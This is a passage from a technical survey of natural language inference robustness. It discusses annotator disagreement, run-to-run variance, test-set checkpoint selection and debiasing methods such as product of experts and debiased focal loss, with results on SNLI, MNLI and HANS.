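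The majority label from the 100 new annotators differed from the gold label on 25 per cent of the SNLI examples and 32 per cent of the MNLI ones. In one SNLI pair, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label is *entailment*, but 93 of the new annotators chose *neutral*. The annotators split evenly on whether a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

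The paper measures disagreement by the entropy of the answers,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of annotators who chose label $i$. It is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly between two labels. The headphones pair has an entropy of 0.37. Accuracy fell from about 90 per cent on the examples with the lowest entropy to about 50 per cent on those with the highest, for encoder models trained on SNLI and MNLI together. Many of the errors that remain on the standard tests are therefore on examples where people disagree too.

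Doubtful labels can also make a model look better than it is. The next table shows RoBERTa-large's scores against the original gold labels and against the majority label among the 100 new ones. For the human row, a separate group gave another 100 labels to each of 200 examples per dataset.

| | SNLI, original labels (%) | SNLI, new majority (%) | MNLI, original labels (%) | MNLI, new majority (%) |
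|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 78.7 | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Majority of a second group | 77.5 | 94 | 66 | 86 |

RoBERTa appears to do about as well as people on these difficult examples when scored against the original labels. When the better-supported labels are used instead, it is 15 points behind people on SNLI and more than 22 points behind on MNLI.

Disagreement over labels cannot explain the largest OOD losses. The low-agreement examples make up about 15 per cent of each development set, and the majority label changed for only 4 to 5 per cent of the set. Linguists also agreed with about 97 per cent of the labels they checked in HANS and ANLI. Disagreement matters more when a model loses only a few points between two ordinary datasets.

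### When datasets define the labels differently

A difference in labelling convention can lower a score more than disagreement among annotators, because it shifts many labels in the same direction. The organisers of the early entailment competitions counted a hypothesis as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it was "most likely true". For an entailment, SNLI's annotators had to write something definitely true. If the premise says that a woman is wearing headphones, the hypothesis that she is listening to music is likely but not certain, so it is an entailment under the competitions' rule and neutral under SNLI's. A model that has learned one rule will make errors under the other even if it understands both sentences.

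SICK's narrower definition of contradiction has the same effect. The probe's 31-point gain on SICK may come partly from learning that definition and partly from learning patterns left by the program that generated the sentences. Delbari and Pilehvar's figures can't separate the two. Counting errors of each type by hand would help, as would relabelling a sample under the training set's rules.

Another approach is to avoid the disputed label. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, removed neutral examples from their datasets so that differing annotation policies would not affect the comparison. This works for datasets that differ mainly in where *neutral* begins, but less well for HANS, which merges *neutral* and *contradiction* into one label. Many of HANS's non-entailed pairs have a hypothesis that is possible but unproven, and a model trained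 without neutral examples has had no training on such hypotheses.

### How much the score varies between runs

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* tested 100 models that started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training data. The table gives their scores on MNLI and on the HANS examples where each heuristic fails.

| Test | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
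|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | under 0.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |

Accuracy varied even more on some individual patterns. On pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", it ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. On MNLI, by contrast, any two runs gave the same label to an average of 93.1 per cent of examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526, some of which look mislabelled.

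This variation makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. Suppose a researcher trains two methods $n$ times each, and both have a standard deviation of 12 points on the lexical-overlap examples. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of

$$12\sqrt{2/n}$$

points, which is 17 for a single run of each method and 7.6 for five. With five runs each, the difference has to be about 15 points to reach two standard errors. For a 5-point difference to do so, each method needs about 46 runs.

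Adding more examples from the same templates wouldn't help much. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why by splitting the variance of a score into two parts. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets example $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. For a test set of $N$ examples,

$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

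The first term is the variance the score would have if each example varied independently, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second term is large when many examples tend to become right or wrong together. Across ten runs of BERT, the score's standard deviation was 1.51 points on HANS, compared with the 0.10 that independent examples would have given. The two figures were 3.76 and 0.33 on the numerical stress test, and 0.24 and 0.18 on MNLI.

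Zhou and colleagues traced the covariance on HANS to its templates. Pairs from one template are so alike that a run usually gets most of them right or most of them wrong, so the 30,000 pairs amount to far fewer independent observations. Their figure for HANS is much lower than the 12 points in the table above because it covers the whole test set, including the entailed half, where every run scores near 100 per cent. The overall HANS score can therefore look stable even when accuracy on the non-entailed half varies between runs.

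It is unclear which part of the network differs between a good run and a bad one. Delbari and Pilehvar compared two BERT runs that scored 67.6 and 52.8 per cent on HANS, and their probe found almost the same separability in both, 95.5 and 95.0 per cent. They infer that the encoders learned the same things and that only the classifiers' boundaries differ. But if the probe scores 95 per cent by recognising templates, it would do so on either encoder, even if the two had learned different things. Juneja and colleagues' clusters also suggest that the runs differ across the whole network.

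### Choosing a model by its test score

Researchers normally save copies of a model (checkpoints) during training and keep the one that does best on a development set. Most controlled sets have no separate development set, so researchers may be tempted to choose a checkpoint using the test set itself. Zhou and colleagues measured how much this kind of choice affects scores. They split each test set, used 80 per cent to choose among BERT-base's checkpoints, and scored the chosen one on the remaining 20 per cent.

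| Test set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI (%) | Checkpoint chosen on the same kind of test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 |
| Antonymy stress test | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Word-overlap stress test | 59.9 | 66.0 |
| Numerical stress test | 41.1 | 48.2 |

The gains of 3 to 7 points required no new training method. They were measured on examples that were not used for selection, so selecting on the same examples used for the reported score could inflate it further. Tuning a learning rate or the strength of a robustness method on HANS has the same effect, and a method with more settings to tune has more chances to benefit. If such a method is compared with a baseline tuned only on MNLI, part of its apparent improvement comes from selection.

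MNLI accuracy is a poor guide to which checkpoint will do best on these tests. Within a run, accuracy on MNLI and SNLI rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations above 0.95, but neither tracked accuracy on the numerical or word-overlap tests well. Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the target test didn't reliably make results more stable either. On the word-overlap test, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.88 to 2.70 points. Zhou and colleagues advise against treating scores on these test sets as benchmark results, because the sets are so easy to overfit, and recommend using them to probe the effects of changes to a model.

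### Which test sets still tell models apart?

A test set also stops being informative once ordinary fine-tuning does well on it. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected the pairings of training and test data used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022. They fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For 14 pairings across several language tasks, at least one model scored over 90 per cent in distribution and lost no more than 3 points out of distribution.

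For NLI, the table gives the best score on each test among models that reached at least 85 per cent in distribution.

| Test set | Best score (%) |
|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 |
| Glockner and colleagues' single-word changes | 97.9 |
| MNLI matched, Hard examples | 88.4 |
| SNLI, Hard examples | 85.5 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 |
| ANLI, rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 66.0, 53.5, 49.6 |

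By 2023, a new method that started from a strong enough model had little room to improve on single-word changes or on HANS's lexical-overlap part. An improvement shown only on BERT-base might be no more than a better pre-trained model would give anyway. These scores are the best of many models on the test itself, so a typical model does worse. Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9 per cent for HANS as a whole, which can't be right, because the scores on its three equally sized parts could average at most 80.1.

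A high out-of-distribution (OOD) score can also be misleading, because the training and test sets may share the same shortcuts. In question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that some OOD sets are worse at revealing shortcuts than a simple in-distribution test, partly for this reason. Testing an SNLI model on MNLI carries this risk, since annotators wrote both datasets under nearly the same instructions.

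### Does success on one test set carry over to another?

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo 2, on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. The table shows results for the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on SNLI. Neutral examples were removed, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Model | SNLI (%) | MNLI (%) | SciTail (%) | HANS (%) | ANLI (%) | PAWS (%) |
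|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo 2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so if only one dataset is tested, which model looks better depends on which dataset is used.

Scores on two OOD sets can still rise together during training simply because the model is getting better at NLI in general. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues recorded the in-distribution score $s_t^{\text{ind}}$ and the score $s_t^{d}$ on each OOD set $d$ at many checkpoints $t$. For each OOD set they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score from the in-distribution one, and kept the remainder:

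$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}})$$

The partial correlation between test sets $d_1$ and $d_2$ is the ordinary correlation between their remainders,

$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

Suppose checkpoints that score 85 per cent on MNLI usually score 60 on HANS and 52 on ANLI. A checkpoint with the same MNLI score that gets 64 on HANS and 49 on ANLI has remainders of +4 and −3. If the two remainders have opposite signs for most checkpoints, the partial correlation is negative, even if both scores rose over the whole run.

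They found no consistent pattern. The partial correlation between two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and using larger models or a different training set did not reliably strengthen the correlations. If the in-distribution score is already known, a good HANS score therefore does little to help predict performance on ANLI.

The experiment is limited evidence about robustness methods. Models that see 128 examples have little chance to learn MNLI's rarer artefacts, and Boglioni and colleagues compared checkpoints within training runs, not models trained with different methods. A method that really taught word order might improve scores on several tests at once, but its author would have to run several tests to show that.

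### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair comparison between a robustness method and standard fine-tuning would follow these steps:

1. Use the same pre-trained model and training data for both, and include a pre-trained model strong enough that the chosen tests are neither solved nor at chance.
2. Choose checkpoints and settings on in-distribution data, or on an OOD set that the results leave out. Give the baseline as much tuning as the new method.
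3. Test on several sets, with at least one domain-shift, one controlled and one adversarial set, and state which kind each is.
4. Before training, check how each test set defines *neutral* and *contradiction*. Relabel a sample if its rules differ from those of the training data, and score high- and low-agreement examples separately where enough labels exist.
5. Train each method at least ten times, and more if the expected gain is small compared with the variation between runs. Report the mean and standard deviation.
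6. Report the in-distribution score and both halves of any test like HANS, so that readers can distinguish better inference from a shift towards answering *non-entailment*.

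## Does discounting a shortcut-only model's predictions help?

Discounting a shortcut-only model's predictions raises accuracy on tests that target the shortcut, such as HANS, but barely changes accuracy on ordinary examples from other datasets. Researchers first train a bias model that receives only the shortcut as input or is too weak to learn much else. They then train the main model with a loss that gives it little credit for predicting what the bias model already predicts, and discard the bias model at test time.

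The bias model can be a hypothesis-only classifier when the artefacts are in the wording of hypotheses. For HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) used a linear classifier with five features. Two are the lexical-overlap and subsequence heuristics, and the other three measure how similar the words of the premise and hypothesis are.

### The product of experts

The standard way to combine the models is the product of experts. If $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the bias model and the main model give to the labels, the combined prediction is

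$$p_c = \text{softmax}(\log p_m + \log p_b)$$

This multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss of $p_c$, but only the main model's weights change. If $z_k$ is the main model's score for label $k$ before the softmax, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_c(k) - \delta_{yk}$$

where $\delta_{yk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Standard fine-tuning has the same gradient with $p_m(k)$ in place of $p_c(k)$.

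Suppose the bias model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying these gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, which rescale to about (0.89, 0.07, 0.04). If the first label is correct, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of only 0.11, compared with 0.50 in standard fine-tuning. If the third label is correct, the magnitude is 0.96, compared with 0.80. The main model therefore learns little from an example the bias model gets right, and slightly more than usual from one the bias model gets wrong.

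On MNLI's 2,419 full-overlap pairs, a model that sees only the overlap learns to predict *entailment* with probability 0.89. When the main model predicts 0.5, combining it with this bias model already gives 0.89, so the upward and downward pulls on the main model's prediction cancel out and it stays at 0.5.

With a product of experts, a feature that separates the 261 counterexamples from the rest gets no more gradient than it would in standard fine-tuning after the model had learned the overlap rule. The method therefore removes the training signal for the shortcut without adding any for word order. Clark and colleagues raise a related concern, that the method effectively shrinks the training set because the combined prediction is already mostly right on examples the bias model handles well.

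They justify the formula with Bayes' rule. Let $x_b$ be the shortcut and $x_{-b}$ everything else in the example. If the two are independent once the label is known, then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x_{-b})\,\frac{p(y \mid x_b)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose the shortcut features $x_b$ and the rest of the input $x_{-b}$ are independent given the label $y$. Then $p(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x_b)\,p(y \mid x_{-b})/p(y)$, and with balanced labels $p(y)$ is constant and can be ignored. The bias model, which uses only the shortcut, supplies $p(y \mid x_b)$, which leaves the main model to learn $p(y \mid x_{-b})$. The independence assumption fails if some other feature of the text indicates when the shortcut is unreliable.

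### Other losses that use a bias model

He, Zha and Wang (2019) derived the same formula by fitting residuals in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They add the two models' scores before the softmax and train the main model to supply what the bias model's scores lack. With cross-entropy loss, adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities, so residual fitting is a product of experts.

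Learned mixing, also from Clark and colleagues, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias model on each example:

$$p_c = \text{softmax}(\log p_m + g(x)\log p_b)$$

Here $g(x)$ is a non-negative number computed from the main model's last hidden layer. At $g = 1$ this is the ordinary product, and at $g = 0$ the bias model has no effect. Training can therefore drive $g$ to 0 and let the main model learn the shortcut anyway, which sometimes happened. A second version adds a penalty that keeps the bias model's contribution from becoming uniform. The strength of that penalty needs tuning, and Clark and colleagues tuned it on the test sets.

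Debiased focal loss doesn't combine the predictions at all. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, multiply each example's ordinary loss by a weight that depends on the bias model's probability for the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - p_b(y_i)\right)^{\gamma} \log p_m(y_i)$$

The table compares the pull towards the correct label under each loss, using the predictions from the example above.

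| Loss | First label correct | Third label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Product of experts | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Learned mixing, $g = 0.5$ | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The exponent $\gamma$ can overcorrect. Suppose a bias model gives *entailment* a probability of $q$ on some group of pairs, and a share $q$ of them really are entailments. After weighting, the entailments and the other pairs count in the ratio

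$$q(1-q)^{\gamma} : (1-q)q^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the two sides are equal, so the shortcut carries no information. With $\gamma = 2$, the default in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, the ratio is $(1-q) : q$, the inverse of the original. On MNLI's full-overlap pairs, a model given only the overlap would learn to give *entailment* a probability of 0.11. A real model has other features available, but the loss still encourages it to treat overlap as evidence against entailment.

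Confidence regularisation, which Utama and others proposed in 2020, keeps every example at full weight and changes the training target. A teacher model and a bias model first train separately on the same data. The method makes the teacher's predictions less confident wherever the bias model was confident, and a new model learns to match the softened predictions. The new model still learns from a pair like "A boy in a large pool" and "Nobody is in a pool", but training does not push it to be certain of the answer.

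### Tests with planted shortcuts

Clark and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in MNLI to see when each loss works. In one version, they started each training hypothesis with a number that matched the label 80 per cent of the time. In another, the number matched the label only 3 per cent of the time, so it usually ruled one label out. In a third, a mark at the end of the hypothesis showed whether the number was reliable, but the bias model couldn't see that mark. The test examples had random numbers. The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM.

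| Loss | Number suggests a label (%) | Number rules out a label (%) | Reliability varies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Weighting with $\gamma = 1$ | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixing | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Trained with random numbers | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Weighting hardly helped when the number ruled out one label. The bias model then gave the correct label a probability of about one half on almost every example, so all the weights were nearly the same. The product of experts still worked, because it uses the probabilities of all three labels.

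When reliability varied, the product overcorrected. On examples where the mark showed that the number was unreliable, the main model gave the suggested label an average probability of 22.5 per cent, when the correct figure was 33. It had learned to subtract the bias model's contribution from its own answer, which makes sense in training but causes errors once the bias model is removed. Learned mixing set $g$ to nearly 0 on those examples and gave the suggested label a probability of 34.5 per cent.

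He and colleagues added the name of a label to the start of SNLI hypotheses. When 90 per cent of the training examples named the correct label, standard models lost about 20 points on test examples with random names. Models trained by residual fitting with a hypothesis-only bias model lost at most about 5. But if every training example named its correct label, no method could work, because the bias model would predict every training label perfectly and the main model would get no gradient.

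### Gains on HANS

HANS is harder than the planted tests because nobody can specify exactly which features make up MNLI's artefacts. The table gives results for BERT-base trained on MNLI, with bias models that use features based on the overlap between the two sentences. The last row comes from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), whose bias model also used a few negation and length features.

| Loss | Source | MNLI, before and after (%) | HANS, before and after (%) |
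|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2, 83.0 | 62.4, 67.9 |
| Learned mixing | Clark and colleagues | 84.2, 84.3 | 62.4, 64.0 |
| Learned mixing with penalty | Clark and colleagues | 84.2, 84.0 | 62.4, 66.2 |
| Weighting with $\gamma = 1$ | Clark and colleagues | 84.2, 83.5 | 62.4, 69.2 |
| Product of experts | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5, 84.2 | 61.9, 66.3 |
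| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5, 84.0 | 61.9, 69.3 |
| Product of experts | Ravuru and Srivastava | 84.6, 83.7 | 52.4, 63.8 |

Every method improved on its own baseline, and simple weighting did as well as the more elaborate methods. But the baselines differ by ten points for nominally the same model, and Ravuru and Srivastava's debiased BERT scores barely higher than Clark and colleagues' ordinary one. A better encoder also helps more than any of these losses. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa-base scored 74.5 per cent with standard fine-tuning, higher than every BERT in the table, and the product of experts raised it only to 78.0.

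BERT's gains on non-entailed pairs differed across the three heuristics, which section averages don't show. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, accuracy on these pairs rose from 9.5 to 54.3 per cent for lexical overlap, from 5.3 to 29.0 for constituent, and from 1.4 to 15.3 for subsequence. They report that accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97 per cent, but their scores imply that it fell from about 99 to 95.

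Overall, the share of non-entailed pairs that the model labelled *entailment* fell from 95 to 67 per cent, while its accuracy on entailed pairs fell by about 5 points. It therefore got better at telling the two apart, unlike the BERT that Delbari and Pilehvar trained on data balanced by overlap. Part of the gain may still come from a shift in the decision threshold. When a model answers *entailment* to nearly everything, small differences in its probabilities don't affect its answers, and raising the threshold for *entailment* reveals them. A useful control would be to raise that threshold on an ordinary BERT and measure how much of the gain this recovers.

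### Do the gains come from discounting overlap?

Some of the improvement on HANS came from bias models that had no access to overlap. He and colleagues compared three bias models: one given only the hypothesis, one given the words of both sentences without their order, and one given hand-made features for overlap, negation and length. The table gives F1 scores on the non-entailed pairs. F1 combines the share of those pairs a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts *non-entailment*. A model that always predicts *non-entailment* scores 66.7.

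| Training of BERT | MNLI accuracy (%) | Lexical overlap (F1) | Subsequence (F1) | Constituent (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Residual fitting, hypothesis only | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Residual fitting, unordered words | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Residual fitting, hand-made features | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| Deleting what the hand-made features predict | 51.7 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 |

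The high scores in the bottom row are misleading. The model trained without any of the examples the bias model got right answers *non-entailment* almost every time, and its MNLI accuracy collapsed.

The hand-made features gave the best results on two of the three heuristics, as one would expect, but the hypothesis-only bias model did best on lexical overlap. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also used a hypothesis-only bias model, but their HANS accuracy fell from 61.9 per cent to 60.4 with the product of experts and 60.6 with debiased focal loss.

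Training time could explain the difference. He et al. trained BERT for eight epochs with residual fitting, because it converged slowly, but for only four with the standard loss. In Bandel et al.'s experiments, longer training alone improved BERT-base by 40 points on such pairs. Results on these pairs also vary widely by chance between runs. A fair test would train the baseline for as long as the debiased model and add a second baseline whose bias model has nothing to do with overlap.

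### Small changes on other datasets

A model that no longer relies on artefacts should do better on datasets that lack them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other datasets.

| Test set | Standard (%) | Product of experts (change in points) | Debiased focal loss (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 67.6 | +3.8 | +1.7 |
| SPR | 59.9 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
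| JOCI | 50.1 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| SICK | 57.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| MNLI matched | 74.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| MNLI mismatched | 74.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The six sets not shown gained between 0.4 and 1.6 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected no improvement on MNLI, because its annotators left much the same artefacts as SNLI's, and a model loses some accuracy when it ignores cues that still work. They interpret the gains elsewhere as better generalisation. But they used each test set's own development data to choose the debiasing strength for that set from seven values, while the standard model had no equivalent setting to tune. Selection alone might produce gains of about a point, so only the gains on SciTail and perhaps SPR are convincing.

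The product of experts also made little difference when Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI. The model scored 80.1 per cent with the standard loss and 80.2 per cent with the product of experts. The debiased model scored 23, 28 and 30 per cent on the three rounds of ANLI, all below chance.

The gains also don't extend to every controlled test. When He and colleagues tried their models on the negation stress test, BERT's F1 on entailed pairs was 2.4 with standard training, and the three debiased versions scored 4.3, 7.3 and 17.9. He and colleagues point out that the test's added phrase both breaks the link between negation and the label and makes the input itself unusual, and a bias model can correct only for the broken link.

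Among natural examples, discounting helps most clearly on the Hard subsets, which contain the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. With BERT, the product of experts raised accuracy on SNLI's Hard subset from 80.5 to 82.2 per cent, and debiased focal loss raised it to 83.0 per cent. Because these examples come from SNLI, they test only whether the model relies less on the hypothesis.

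### The cost in distribution

Debiased models usually lose accuracy on their own training dataset. Some loss is inevitable because shortcuts are useful there, and He and colleagues add that discounting examples leaves less data to learn from. BERT lost little with Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts, falling from 90.5 to 90.1 per cent on SNLI. InferSent, an older recurrent network, fell from 84.2 to 80.4 per cent with the same method, and to 73.5 with debiased focal loss. A weak network seems less able to find other useful patterns when it can't use the shortcut.

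A small loss in accuracy doesn't show that the debiasing worked. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that a small encoder's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.3 to 89.1 per cent, while its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9 to 45.0 per cent. Despite the title, the method weights each example by the inverse of the bias model's confidence, whichever label that model favours. It therefore also discounts examples that the bias model gets confidently wrong, which are the counterexamples a model most needs.

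### When nobody has named the shortcut

Overlap features can serve as a bias model only because McCoy and colleagues had already identified the overlap shortcut. A more general approach assumes that networks learn shortcuts first because they are easier than the task, so a model limited in size or training data will learn mostly shortcuts. Sanh and others (2021) used a very small BERT as the bias model, while Utama and others (2020) used a full-sized one trained on only a small part of the training set.

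*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) re-implemented these methods in a single codebase. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on the HANS pairs where each heuristic is wrong, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Bias model | Loss | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 6.5 ± 3.0 |
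| Overlap features | Product of experts | 65.3 ± 4.8 | 17.4 ± 1.8 |
| Overlap features | Debiased focal loss | 67.4 ± 9.7 | 28.4 ± 6.6 |
| BERT trained on a small subset | Confidence regularisation | 53.2 ± 14.2 | 18.4 ± 5.9 |
| BERT trained on a small subset | Debiased focal loss | 57.1 ± 13.0 | 38.4 ± 16.4 |
| Very small BERT | Product of experts | 73.1 ± 6.6 | 27.2 ± 5.2 |
| Very small BERT | Debiased focal loss | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 45.9 ± 6.9 |

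The very small BERT did better than the overlap features, even though nobody had specified which shortcuts it should detect. The version trained on a subset was less dependable, and some models that used it failed to converge. With either weak model, the loss also discounts easy but valid inferences, such as concluding "there are animals outdoors" from dogs running in a field, because the weak model gets those right too. Named shortcuts avoid this problem. The loss also gives full weight to mislabelled examples, which a weak model tends to get "wrong".

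Ravuru and Srivastava tried to find shortcuts automatically but in a form that people can read. Their system, UNMASK, works in four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label, and check them again on held-out examples. This stage and the removal of duplicates reduced 625 proposals to 10.
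3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. If the trained classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.
4. The surviving patterns become the inputs of a simple bias model.

The ten patterns included three kinds of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and hypotheses much longer than their premises. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Removing overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of *entailment* by 15 points on average. One edit often removed several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of any single pattern. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten NLI examples kept their label.

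The third stage matters because a strong correlation in the data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. The odds of *contradiction* were ten times as high for pairs with a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, yet removing this pattern had no significant effect on either model. The test had only 27 usable rewrites, too few to rule out a modest effect.

UNMASK's bias model raised the score on HANS from 52.4 to 63.8 per cent. The three runs varied widely, scoring 37, 51 and 75 per cent on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. A simpler bias model, built from the ten single words most associated with a label, reached 60.5 per cent on HANS in one run. So most of the gain didn't need the elaborate search, and a bias model without overlap features had again helped on a test of overlap.

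### Removing the information instead

Adversarial removal tries to delete the shortcut from the model's representation of the text. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis alone, and the encoder trains to make it fail. If $L_{\text{NLI}}$ is the main loss and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the adversary's loss, the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$ while the encoder minimises

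$$L_{\text{NLI}} - \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the removal. Belinkov and others applied this to NLI in 2019. An encoder can fool one adversary and still leave the information readable to another, so Joe Stacey and others used several adversaries at once in 2020.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues object to removing the information a hypothesis-only classifier uses, because the task requires some of it, which would include negation. The results for InferSent support their objection. On SNLI's Hard examples, where removal should have helped most, Belinkov and others' method lowered accuracy from 68.9 per cent to 66.3, while the product of experts raised it to 73.7.

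A more recent erasure method, LEACE, did even worse on BERT. It finds the directions in a representation that encode a given feature and projects them out. When Ravuru and Srivastava used it to erase the shortcuts that UNMASK had found, BERT's score fell by about 15 points on MNLI, and its accuracy on SNLI fell from 80.1 to 62.6 per cent. The product of experts leaves the features in place and changes only how much the model gains by relying on them, so it suits cues such as negation and overlap, which are relevant but not enough to determine the label.

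### Debiased models still encode the shortcut

Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiased models tended to represent the shortcut more clearly than models with standard fine-tuning. They trained a linear probe to tell from BERT's representation whether a pair had full word overlap, and measured how many times shorter a description of the answers became when it could use the representation. A ratio of 1 would mean that the representation was no help. On MNLI, the ratio was 1.9 for pre-trained BERT, 3.2 after standard fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. On SNLI, five of the seven debiased models also had a higher ratio than the standard one.

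They conclude that the better a method works on the test set, the more accessible it makes the shortcut. Six of their seven correlations are positive, but each rests on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5 per cent level. The better evidence is that raising $\gamma$ in the debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 made overlap steadily easier to read from the representation. This would be expected if training with a high $\gamma$ leads the model to count overlap against entailment, since the model has to detect overlap to do so.

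A shortcut may be harmless even if a probe can read it from a model's representations, as Mendelson and Belinkov acknowledge. A model has to detect that two sentences share all their words before it can give their order more weight. But the debiased models showed little sign of doing this. The same kind of probe can test whether a representation encodes a swap of two neighbouring words. The ratio was 2.41 in pre-trained BERT, 1.61 after standard fine-tuning and 1.67 on average after debiasing. Fine-tuning had removed much of BERT's information about word order, and debiasing restored almost none of it.

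If the encoder captures the needed information but the classifier misuses it, as Delbari and Pilehvar argue, replacing the classifier might be enough. Ravuru and Srivastava froze BERT's encoder and retrained only the classifier, using MNLI examples balanced by the shortcuts they had found. The model lost 3.4 points on MNLI and did not improve on HANS. Delbari and Pilehvar's probe did much better on HANS, but they had trained it on HANS pairs.

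### Moving from one shortcut to another

Ravichander and others found in 2023 that debiasing a model against one shortcut can increase its reliance on others, as Stacey and colleagues note in reviewing this work. The way the loss weights examples makes this plausible. With a hypothesis-only bias model, the loss discounts contradictions that contain "nobody". But the bias model can't detect word overlap with the premise, so full-overlap entailments without a word that gives away the label keep most of their weight and make up a larger share of the total gradient. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' small drops on HANS after hypothesis-only debiasing are consistent with this, though they are within the variation between runs.

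Their answer is to combine several bias models in a joint product of experts, which multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of every bias model. With one bias model for the hypothesis and one for overlap, BERT reached 68.0 per cent on HANS and 78.6 on MNLI's mismatched Hard examples, up from 61.9 and 77.6. The overlap model alone had given 66.3 and 77.9, so adding the hypothesis model did not weaken protection against the overlap shortcut.

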